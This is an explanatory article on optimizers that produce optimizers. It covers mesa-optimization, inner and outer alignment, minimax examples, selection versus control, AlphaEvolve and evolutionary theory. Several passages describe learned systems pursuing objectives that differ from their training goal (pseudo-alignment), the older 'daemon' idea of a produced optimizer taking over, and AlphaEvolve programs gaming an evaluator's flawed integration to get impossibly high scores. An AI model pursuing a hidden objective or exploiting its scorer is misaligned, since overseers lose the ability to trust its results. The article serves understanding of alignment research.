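# Optimizers that produce optimizers: planning programs, biological evolution and trained neural networks

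## What it means for one optimizer to produce another

An optimizer is a system that searches through a set of candidates and keeps those that score well on some criterion. A route planner that compares roads by travel time is an optimizer. So is the procedure that trains an artificial neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve. An optimizer can produce another optimizer. For example, a search over computer programs can return a program that plans, and natural selection produced animals that plan, although it does not plan itself. The process that selects is the outer optimizer, and the system it produces is the inner optimizer. Artificial intelligence safety researchers have taken the most interest in this nesting, because an inner optimizer may appear where nobody intended one and may search by a different criterion from the one that selected it.

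Most of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls the optimizer that produces another the "base optimizer" and the one it produces the "mesa-optimizer".

### Optimized and optimizing

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible settings of a model, and planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans. A network that classifies images generally does not qualify. Training has given it a low error rate, but when it receives a photograph,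 it does not search through possible labels for the one that scores best on an objective of its own.

The standard example of a product of optimization that is not itself an optimizer is a bottle cap. A human designer searched through possible shapes and kept one that held water, but the cap is a rigid object that compares nothing. Abram Demski thought of the example in a conversation with Daniel Filan. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) uses it to argue against a definition on which a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. On that definition, the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, because without the cap the water would spill or evaporate.

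Filan did not find the cap example fully convincing, because one can reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a shorter description of the cap than calling it an optimizer, and that only things without such a description count as optimizers. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. He could not earn money without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. It still seems wrong to call it an optimizer of his bank balance. He wanted a criterion that someone could apply to a program's source code without running the program. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed one. Researchers still dispute whether an optimizer must represent its objective explicitly.

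### Two levels in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a picture of a maze, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer gives an output such as "move left".

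An algorithm called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. Programmers choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For example, if there is a single weight *w* and the loss is (*w* − 3)², then at *w* = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. A step one tenth the size of the slope raises *w* to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving reward, the aim is to raise the expected reward instead, and the procedure can be much the same.

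Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to improve its outputs, but it does not specify how the network computes them. Any computation that the weights can encode is a possible result of training. The network might learn a large collection of heuristics, which are fixed rules, tuned during training, that map situations to actions. It might instead learn a planning algorithm, which predicts where several courses of action would lead and picks the one with the best predicted result. In that case the network is a second optimizer, because it searches among plans whenever it runs, while gradient descent searches among weights during training.

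### Three objectives

The outer objective is the criterion by which the outer optimizer selects systems, and in machine learning the programmers write it. The inner objective is the criterion by which the inner optimizer selects its own plans or actions. Nobody writes the inner objective; it is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good performance in the training environment. A network that consists only of heuristics has no inner objective.

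An outside observer may infer a third objective from a system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward that would explain it. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap scores perfectly on the objective "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", but knowing this is useless. The behavioural objective of an inner optimizer is likely to be more informative, because the optimizer systematically selects its actions by a single criterion. This expectation assumes that internal search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent. Hubinger and colleagues stated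 this assumption explicitly and thought it reasonable, but left open whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherence.

The outer objective affects the network only through training. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network computes its actions without reference to the outer objective. An inner optimizer will still score well on that objective in familiar conditions, because training selected it for doing so. In unfamiliar conditions, its actions follow the inner objective, which may favor different actions than the outer objective does.

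Suppose, for example, that an agent is trained by reinforcement learning to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and that every door in training happens to be red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would have produced the same rewards, so further training on those mazes could not distinguish the two rules. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first rule rewards only reaching a door, and the second only reaching a red object. If the agent reliably goes to the door in this new maze, the paper calls it robustly aligned. If it reliably goes to the red object instead, the paper calls this pseudo-alignment. The agent may also wander without reaching either.

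Trained systems usually fail in new conditions by blundering, which is a loss of skill. An agent that steers efficiently through an unfamiliar maze to the wrong object has kept its skill, and only its objective has failed to carry over. Evan Hubinger made the same distinction with another maze example in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). In his example, the training mazes are small and a green arrow marks the exit. The later mazes are larger and the arrow is somewhere in the middle, so an agent can fail because the maze is too hard for it, or it can navigate the maze well but go to the arrow instead of the exit.

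Neither maze proves that the agent is an inner optimizer. A network with well-tuned rules for approaching red things could also reach the red object, and it would have a behavioural objective but no inner one. One has to look for a search inside the network to tell the cases apart, which is why the 2019 definition refers to internal structure.

Filan questioned that choice because gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and people understand the insides of networks poorly, so it might be easier to predict how a trained network will behave than what it will contain. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that a network that searches and a network of heuristics can give identical outputs on every training example and then diverge on new ones, as can two networks that search by different objectives. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, the built-in leanings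 of a training process towards some solutions over others, such as simpler ones. How simple a solution is depends on how it works inside. This is a good reason to study internals, but it doesn't make them easier to study, and a purely behavioural definition is still usable for anyone who only wants to describe what a system does.

Two further terms have spread well beyond this paper. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the inner objective and the outer one. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the outer objective and what the programmers wanted. If the programmers wanted the agent to leave the maze by the nearest door but rewarded it for reaching any door, outer alignment would fail even if the agent learned the reward rule perfectly.

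### Meta-optimization and sub-agents

Engineers also build optimizers whose task is to improve other optimizers, such as a learning system that tunes gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues call this meta-optimization and distinguish it from their own subject, mesa-optimization. In mesa-optimization the task can be anything, such as getting through mazes, and the result is an optimizer because searching helps with that task, not because somebody asked for one. They translate "meta" as Greek for above and "mesa" as Greek for below, so a meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it.

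*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the mesa-optimizer in deep learning as the neural network itself, insofar as it implements an optimization process, rather than a small agent that has formed inside the network. The outer optimizer is usually a plain algorithm and need not be an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper.

Earlier writing discussed agents inside agents. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can either think about rockets directly or simulate an alien civilization and ask it for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but also subtly serves their own values. The simulated civilization is a separate party with its own interests, unlike anything inside a maze-solving network that compares routes.

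### Bits of optimization

Hubinger and colleagues measure how much optimizing a search has done by counting how many times it halves its space of candidates. Each halving is one bit. Suppose a planner starts with 1,024 possible routes. Ten halvings leave a single route, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the search has supplied 10 bits. If it stops with four routes that it cannot tell apart, it has supplied 8 bits. In general, a search that narrows *N* candidates to *k* supplies log₂(*N*/*k*) bits.

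The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where it is worded differently. Yudkowsky counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the total number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If a route ranks fourth out of 1,024, four routes are at least as good, including the route itself. That is one in 256, which gives 8 bits under both versions.

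The number measures how small a target the search hit, but not how much effort the search took. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula has no term for the number of trials, which is a fair complaint if one wants to compare the efficiency of search methods. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody will be able to calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems. The measure is still useful for thinking about nested optimizers, because the bits behind a good action can come from either level. The outer optimizer can supply them once, by tuning a rule in advance, or the inner optimizer can supply them anew in each situation. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which its programmers designed once but which had to search again in every game.

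### From "daemons" to mesa-optimizers

The idea is older than its present name. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on SL4, an early mailing list, why human beings are not "faithful servants of our genes", given that they use birth control and that whole societies have fallen below replacement fertility. He also asked what people who hoped to build a friendly artificial intelligence might learn from this. Dai later reprinted the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, where he recalls that it went mostly unnoticed, that he largely forgot it himself, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016.

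According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, that is also the likely date of Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article on a website of explanatory essays. On Arbital's account, heavy optimization pressure on a system can "crystallize" it into a new optimizer, a "daemon" of the process that applied the pressure, and humans are in this sense daemons of natural selection. The article warned that an advanced AI might produce daemons by accident while optimizing some part of itself, but added that all systems of the day seemed to apply too little pressure for that. The word was still in use in February 2017, when Taylor wrote two posts about daemons, and in May 2018, when Paul Christiano's *Open question* considered whether the smallest circuit that solves a given task could contain one. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*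 records that "inner optimizer" was also in use.

In 2019, Hubinger and his co-authors proposed "mesa-optimizer" as a replacement for "daemon". They explained in a footnote that "daemon" had anthropomorphic connotations because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution, and that they considered the framework around it potentially misleading. "Mesa-optimizer" is also more neutral. Arbital used "daemon" especially for products that were powerful, or misaligned with the system they came from, and described a daemon "erupting" and taking over. A mesa-optimizer can be weak, and its objective can match the outer one exactly. It only has to be produced by an optimizer and to search according to an objective that it represents.

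## A planning program as the inner optimizer

Rohin Shah used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to explain the 2019 definition of an inner optimizer in the Alignment Newsletter (2019), a digest of AI safety research. Suppose someone searches over computer programs for one that plays the game well. The search generates programs, scores each by its results in play and keeps the best. At first it might find some good heuristics, such as "take the centre square" or "if you have two marks in a line, place the third". Eventually it might find minimax, an algorithm that plays perfectly by working out where every possible move leads. The search over programs is then the outer optimizer, and the minimax program is the inner one.

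The search does not have to get that far. Hubinger and colleagues used the same game as an example of a task that does not require an inner optimizer, since simple rules are enough for perfect play. The game is useful here only because it is short enough to work through by hand.

### Minimax with three empty squares

In the position below, each player has made three moves and X is next. Letters mark the empty squares.

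```
 A | X | B
---+---+---
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 C | O | X
```

Shah's two heuristics don't help X choose a move here, because O already holds the centre and X has no line with two marks and an empty square. O has no such line either, so X has nothing to block. A preference for corners doesn't help, because all three empty squares are corners.

A minimax program plays out every possible continuation in the computer's memory before it makes a move on the board. When three squares are left in tic-tac-toe and it is X's turn, X can choose any of the three, O can choose either of the remaining two, and X then takes the last one, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 complete games. The program scores a finished game +1 if X has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if O has won.

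| X plays | O replies | X plays last | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | X completes the left column | +1 |
| A | C | B | X completes the top row | +1 |
| B | A | C | Draw | 0 |
| B | C | A | X completes the top row | +1 |
| C | A | B | Draw | 0 |
| C | B | A | X completes the left column | +1 |

The program then works backwards. It assumes that O will choose the reply that is worst for X, so each of X's moves is worth the lower of its two scores. A is worth min(+1, +1) = +1, while B and C are each worth min(0, +1) = 0. The program plays the move with the highest value, which is A, because max(+1, 0, 0) = +1. This move threatens the top row and the left column at once, and O can block only one of them. The name "minimax" comes from the alternation of minimum and maximum.

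The candidates in this search are the moves A, B and C, each with its continuations, and the criterion is the score of the finished board. The program chooses A because it scored highest. Narrowing three moves to one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of optimization, which the program supplies during the game.

Even here, the inner criterion need not match the outer one. Suppose the outer search ranked programs by how often they beat careless opponents. Minimax treats two drawing moves as equal, even if one sets a trap that a careless opponent would probably miss. The minimax program might still outperform every other program in the search, but it would choose its moves by a slightly different standard from the one used to select it.

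### Variations on the program

Suppose an engineer runs minimax once on every position and stores the best moves in a table. The table is small because there are only 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or a blank, and most of them cannot occur in a game. A program that looks up the current board in this table will play the same move as minimax in every position, including A in the position above. But it is not an optimizer on the 2019 definition, because it does not form alternatives or score them. All the optimizing happened before the first game, when the engineer ran minimax. Hubinger and colleagues write more generally that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input independently, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

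The two programs differ in how easily they adapt to a change in the rules. If three in a row now loses, a programmer can swap the +1 and the −1 in the minimax program and it will play the new game perfectly, but the table is useless until someone recomputes it. A program might also combine the two methods by searching the first time a position comes up and storing the answer, so that it optimizes once and only looks up the move after that.

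A program that looks only two moves ahead, at X's move and O's reply, reaches no finished game in the position above, so it has to estimate how each game will turn out. If it estimates a draw every time, all three moves score 0, and it has a one-in-three chance of picking A at random. A better estimate is the number of lines that X could complete with the next move. After A, that number is 1 whichever square O takes. After B or C, O can reduce it to 0 by replying at A. The program therefore picks A. Both versions are optimizers, because both generate candidate moves and compare them by a score. Chess programs also rely on such estimates, since they cannot play most positions out to the end. Where the estimate is wrong, the search will find a bad move that scores well.

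A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns on the heater if the reading is below the set temperature. It has a criterion, but it isn't an optimizer because it has no candidates to compare. It doesn't predict what would happen if the heater stayed off. A more elaborate controller could predict the temperature ten minutes ahead with the heater on and with it off, then pick the setting whose prediction is closer to the target. That controller would be a tiny optimizer, although people in the room might not notice any difference.

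### Selection and control

A heat-seeking missile, like a thermostat, acts without comparing alternatives, so a theory of optimizers that excludes thermostats for that reason must also exclude the missile. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the 2019 definition, Abram Demski argued that people use "optimizer" for two clusters of things that they should distinguish. A selection process can try any member of a set of options and gets feedback on how good each one is. Only its final output matters. Gradient descent on a network's weights is an example, since it doesn't matter if the early versions of the network are useless.

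A control process gets a single path through the world. The missile cannot fly several routes and keep the best. It uses its heat sensor to correct its course as it flies, and every correction affects which courses remain open to it. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on Demski's distinction, describes how selection could do the missile's task instead. Someone with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back could try points until one contained the target.

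The distinction between selection and control matters for counting bits of optimization. In selection, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so one can compare the result with an option picked at random. A controller produces only one outcome, so an observer has to decide what else could have happened. The observer may also have to infer the controller's target, because the target need not be explicit in the controller.

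Demski sorted several systems in this way. Thermostats are simple controllers. Plants are like very complex thermostats, achieving complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent target written down in them. A guided missile may contain a simple model of where its target is, but Demski expected it to compute its course from formulas rather than by search, though he was not sure about actual missiles. The 2019 definition excludes all of these. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, where every move counts and none can be taken back, but it also chooses each move by selection among positions in its memory. The minimax program for noughts and crosses has the same structure. The program with stored answers is a controller with no selection inside it.

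Control can also be nested inside search. A good search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and because each evaluation takes computing time, that choice is itself a control problem. Some algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and use it to choose the next one.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, and found problems with each. One was that selection has perfect feedback and control does not. But a game-tree search is a selection process that cannot measure the quality of a move directly, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another was that only the final result counts in selection, whereas every step counts in control. Demski considered natural selection obviously a selection process, yet thought it looked more like a process in which every step counts. He ended by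 suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

His practical objection to the 2019 definition does not depend on settling this. A controller with no internal search might still steer powerfully towards something nobody wanted, and the resulting misalignment could be severe even without an explicitly planned betrayal. Shah called the distinction important and thought that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control.

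### Convergence on a target

Hubinger said on AXRP that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define", and mentioned Alex Flint's definition as one existing attempt. Flint, without referring to search, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way.

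Flint's first example is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the next steps start to correct the error, and the program still arrives at about 1.414. Most computer programs would not recover from such interference. Builders working on a house are another example, because they replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls rolling on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap is not one either, because water that has escaped the bottle has no tendency to return.

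A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley meets the definition. Flint accepted this because he regards optimization as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over any barrier makes the system a stronger optimizer. The definition may still be too broad. A metal bar that is hot at one end will settle at an even temperature from a great many starting points, and few people would call it an optimizer. The definition is also hard to apply to a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in a single step, because there is no gradual approach to the answer that could be disturbed.

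Under Flint's definition, a heated room with a thermostat is an optimizing system because the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. A missile and the aircraft it follows also form one, as long as the aircraft stays within reach. So do the minimax program, the board and the opponent, because from any position in which X can still avoid defeat, X does not lose, whatever O does. The same is true of the program with stored answers. The definition concerns the behaviour of the whole system, so it does not distinguish between two programs that always make the same moves.

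Flint has another measure that does distinguish minimax from the table. He calls a system retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. Swapping two numbers does this for minimax, whereas the table would need new entries throughout.

An explicit search can also fail to converge in Flint's sense if we consider only the calculation and not the game. If someone overwrote the value of A with −1 just after the minimax program computed it, the program would not correct the error and would play B or C.

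### Three tests

To find out whether one optimizer has produced another, we need to distinguish a program that runs minimax from one that looks up minimax's stored answers. We can do this with three tests drawn from the cases above.

1. **Are candidates represented?** The system must form more than one possible action, plan or output before settling on one. The table contains only the final move for each position, and the thermostat considers only the present temperature.
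2. **Are they compared by a criterion held inside the system?** A program that lists the legal moves and picks one at random has candidates but no criterion. If it shows the list to a person who picks the best move, the criterion is in the person.
3. **Does the comparison decide what the system does?** Imagine a program that runs minimax and displays the scores for spectators, but moves by the rule "play the first empty corner". In the position above it plays A, just as minimax would, yet the scores have no influence on its play.

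To reveal the problem in that last program, a programmer has to intervene, for example by changing the value of B to +2. If the program still plays A, the comparison does not decide the move. Watching the program play A would not reveal this, and neither would finding the correct scores in its memory.

| System | Candidates represented | Compared by an internal criterion | Comparison decides | Converges robustly (Flint) |
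|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-move search with a guess | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the guess is good enough |
| Table of stored answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax for display only | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the rule it plays by |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Yes |
| Missile that steers by formula | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |

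In Demski's terms, the tests detect selection inside a system. They don't measure how capable or dangerous the system is, and someone who agrees with Demski that controllers matter just as much will also want to study systems that fail all three tests. The tests are still the right ones for judging whether a system searches, because they distinguish cases that can't be told apart by behaviour alone.

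### Searches that return search programs

Researchers have searched over programs and found game-playing search algorithms much like the one in Shah's example. In *Evolution of an Efficient Search Algorithm for the Mate-In-N Problem in Chess* (2007), Hauptman and Sipper used genetic programming, which breeds programs by altering and recombining the more successful ones, to evolve entire game-tree search algorithms. These algorithms looked for a move after which the opponent cannot avoid checkmate within a given number of moves. On the hardest problems, they examined 47% fewer positions than Crafty, a strong chess engine.

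AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to far more varied problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematics problems. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, writes modified versions of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the high-scoring programs become the basis for the next round.

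One example is the problem of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any closed loop of three or four lines. The standard approach is to start from a random arrangement, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that help. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, instead searched among programs that each write out an arrangement. In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", the programs in the population are themselves search procedures. The evaluator gives each program a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, and scores it by the best arrangement it finds. The evolutionary loop is the outer optimizer, and each evolved program is an inner optimizer that generates possible arrangements and looks for good ones.

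The extra level is useful because calling a language model takes much more time and computation than checking one arrangement. If each call produces one arrangement, the outer search can examine only as many arrangements as it makes calls. A call that produces a search procedure can lead to millions of arrangements being examined, because the procedure does the checking itself.

The operators asked AlphaEvolve for search procedures after another approach failed. On the first problem they attempted, they asked it to suggest a mathematical function directly. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also score thousands of simple variations on every suggestion. This was in effect a search method that the operators had fixed in advance, and it did badly because it was too restrictive. They later let AlphaEvolve devise the search method as well, and prompting for search procedures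 gave much better results than prompting for the answer. Because the operators set it the task of searching well, their case is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call meta-optimization than to an inner optimizer that appears unrequested.

The operators left open how the programs should search. For one problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, they told AlphaEvolve about a known method that picks a promising direction of change and moves as far along it as is useful. AlphaEvolve then produced search procedures that used a technique called cubic backtracking, and these lowered the best known upper bound on the constant in question from 1.50992 to 1.5032. On a related problem, after a few hours, AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search produced programs that used gradient-based methods. With several more hours and some additional heuristics, it raised a lower bound to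 0.961, from 0.8962 in its earlier, quick attempt. Other researchers had meanwhile reached 0.901564 with their own gradient-based methods.

The evaluator scores a new program by whether it can improve on the best object found so far, so different kinds of search score well at different stages. Broad exploration may work best at the beginning and small, specialized refinements near the end. Several programs, run in succession, often produce the final object. Georgiev and colleagues could study that object in detail, but they found the evolved search programs hard to interpret, even though these were written in ordinary code.

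The first problem, which the mathematicians attempted before they had thought of search mode, also shows where such a system can go wrong. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular functions that exploited the evaluator's approximate method of integration and received impossibly high scores. The outer objective was at fault, because the evaluator rewarded something other than what the mathematicians wanted. An evolved search program could have a different fault if it ranked objects by its own measure, which did not always agree with the evaluator's. The evaluator scores only the best object that the program finds, so the program would lose points for this measure only when the measure led to worse objects.

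## Natural selection as the outer optimizer

In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit some of their parents' distinctive traits, and some organisms leave more offspring than others. Inherited traits that help organisms reproduce therefore become more common, without anyone scoring the organisms or choosing among them. AlphaEvolve imitates this process but adds an evaluator to score its candidates.

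Hubinger and colleagues count evolution as an outer optimizer. They say its objective is, "to a first approximation", inclusive fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. They add in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny. Biologists have argued since 1930 about whether natural selection maximizes fitness in any sense, and the answer affects how closely evolution resembles the training of a neural network.

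### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a way to write one generation of evolution as the sum of two terms. Give each parent a trait value *z* and a number of offspring *w*, and let Δ*z* be the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. Then

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

where *w̄* is the average number of offspring, Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average trait, and E is an average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. It is positive if parents with high trait values tend to have more offspring. This first term is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

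Take four insects that reproduce without mating:

| Insect | Wing length (mm) | Offspring | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The average wing length is 5 mm, the average number of offspring is 1, and the average product of the two is 6.5, so the covariance is 6.5 − 5 × 1 = 1.5. If every offspring has exactly its parent's wing length, the new generation's wings are 4, 6, 8 and 8 mm long. Their average is 6.5 mm, 1.5 mm more than before. If poor food makes every offspring's wings half a millimetre shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.5 and the average rises by only 1 mm.

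The equation holds for any such population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives it in a few lines and admits that such statements, on their own, have "the arid character of accounting identities". The covariance would still be 1.5 if a falling branch had killed the first insect and its short wings had nothing to do with its death. Such chance changes, which biologists call genetic drift, can spread harmful genes and eliminate useful ones, especially in small populations. Grafen therefore also gives a version that averages over everything that might have happened. In that version, if inheritance is fair, a gene's expected change in frequency depends on whether its bearers have, on average, more offspring relative to the population mean than other individuals do.

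### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) applies similar reasoning to fitness itself. According to *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017), it states that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. The four insects have 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If each offspring inherited its parent's fitness exactly and nothing else changed, the next generation would have 1, 1, 2 and 2 offspring, and the average would rise by 0.5, from 1 to 1.5. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seems to prove that natural selection always raises fitness.

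But suppose the insects' pond can feed only four of them. Then the average number of surviving offspring is still 1 in the next generation, however well adapted the insects are, because their competitors have improved too. Fisher, who treated other members of the species as part of the environment, counted this as a "deterioration of the environment" and expected such losses to cancel most of the gains.

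For decades biologists thought the theorem described the total change in average fitness, and they lost confidence in it when simple models showed that average fitness can fall. Price later showed that the mathematics is sound but covers only part of the change. Fisher gave each gene an average effect, roughly the change in fitness from adding one copy of it to an individual picked at random. The theorem describes how average fitness would change if gene frequencies shifted as they really do but these effects stayed the same.

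Gardner thinks this is the part that matters, and illustrates it with selfishness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that everyone has three offspring minus twice the selfish fraction of the population, and that a selfish individual has one extra. In a wholly selfless population, everyone has three offspring. When half are selfish, the selfish have three and the selfless two, for an average of 2.5. When all are selfish, everyone has two. Selfish individuals always have one more offspring than selfless ones, so selfishness spreads, and average fitness falls from 3 to 2. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which the fitness of a trait depends on how common it and its rivals are. Gardner points out that someone who expected individuals to act as if they maximized their own fitness would have predicted the direction of change correctly. The example does contradict the prediction that evolution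 works for the good of the species.

Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, rejects the idea that Fisher's partial change, which is never negative, is the whole contribution of natural selection. When selection changes gene frequencies, it often changes the average effects of genes too. In the selfishness example, selection itself creates the bad social environment. Birch's objection seems right, and it means that the theorem cannot establish that selection pushes average fitness upwards. Gardner's claim about individuals could still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

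### Relatives and inclusive fitness

Workers in many ant colonies have no offspring, so their behaviour cannot be a way of maximizing offspring. In 1964, William Hamilton explained such behaviour by noting that relatives carry copies of the same genes. Suppose that by helping, an animal has *c* fewer offspring and a relative has *b* more. Helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, a measure of genetic similarity. For full siblings *r* is ½, so helping spreads if the helper gives up one offspring and a sibling gains three, because ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1.

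Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as an individual's own offspring, with the effects of its social environment removed, plus its effects on others' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. Removing the effects of the social environment prevents double counting. If a parent has an extra child because of a brother's help, that child counts toward the brother's inclusive fitness and should not also count toward the parent's.

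Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, show the error that results from counting help received as part of inclusive fitness. Suppose a gene for helping costs its carrier one offspring and gives full siblings 1.5 in total, which counts as 0.75 after weighting by their relatedness of one half. A helper also tends to have helpful siblings, from whom it receives 0.75 on average. Someone who counts both the help received and the help given gets 0.75 − 1 + 0.75 = +0.5 and wrongly predicts that the gene will spread. Counting only the help given, minus its cost, yields 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the gene declines, in agreement with population genetics.

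### From gene frequencies to optimal organisms

Biologists who study behaviour often ask which of an animal's options would maximize its fitness, then check whether the animal behaves that way, usually without knowing which genes are involved. Grafen set out to justify this method by connecting the Price equation to an optimization problem, that of finding a phenotype (body and behaviour) with the highest fitness from a set of possible ones. In his simplest model, fitness is the number of an individual's gametes, or sex cells, that end up in offspring.

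Grafen proves that every individual has an optimal phenotype if and only if two conditions hold. The first is "no scope for selection", which means that no possible gene is changing in frequency. The second is "no potential for selection", which means that no mutant with another of the available phenotypes would spread. The proofs assume fair inheritance, and this simplest version excludes social behaviour, which he added in another paper. The proofs do not establish that populations reach the optimum.

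Sickle-cell disease shows that natural selection cannot always give everyone the fittest combination of genes. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. If the fitness of people with no copy, one copy and two copies were 0.9, 1 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the population would settle at a point where about 79% of babies have no copy, 20% have one and 1% have two. Selection cannot give everyone exactly one copy because, on average, only half the children of two one-copy parents inherit exactly one.

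This stable population does not contradict Grafen's theorem, because it does not meet his first condition. That condition covers hypothetical genes as well as real ones, and a gene found only in people with one sickle-cell copy would have increased. The theorem therefore does not apply to a case in which evolution has stopped and most individuals are not optimal. Birch concludes that Grafen's links do not establish a biologically significant maximization principle. Sarkar adds in *Formal Darwinism* that under frequency-dependent selection it is implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness.

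### Limits of the hill-climbing picture

In 1932 Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape in which height is average fitness. This is almost the same as gradient descent, except that the population moves uphill. Birch explains that the picture is accurate in one special case, where average fitness rises reliably if a single gene affects fitness, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and fitness does not depend on how common each variant is.

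The picture of natural selection as hill climbing can fail with just two genes. In 1964 Patrick Moran constructed a model in which natural selection lowers average fitness and the population settles far from any peak. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm a child who inherits it alongside different ones. With frequency-dependent selection, a population can settle at a point of minimum fitness, where it may split into groups that evolve in different directions. In these cases the population stops on a slope or in a valley, with no outside force holding it there, rather than on a low hill, where gradient descent can also get stuck.

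Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. A genetic obstacle causes each temporary stop, and new mutations may eventually remove it. At the last stop, each individual does as well as it can given what the others do. Birch accepts this only for populations whose environment stays the same for long enough and whose genes are flexible enough to allow the change, and theory cannot guarantee either condition.

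### The dispute over inclusive fitness

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) reports that 137 biologists signed one of the replies criticizing their paper. Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson attacked the theory again in 2013, arguing that the study of social behaviour does not need a universal quantity that evolution maximizes.

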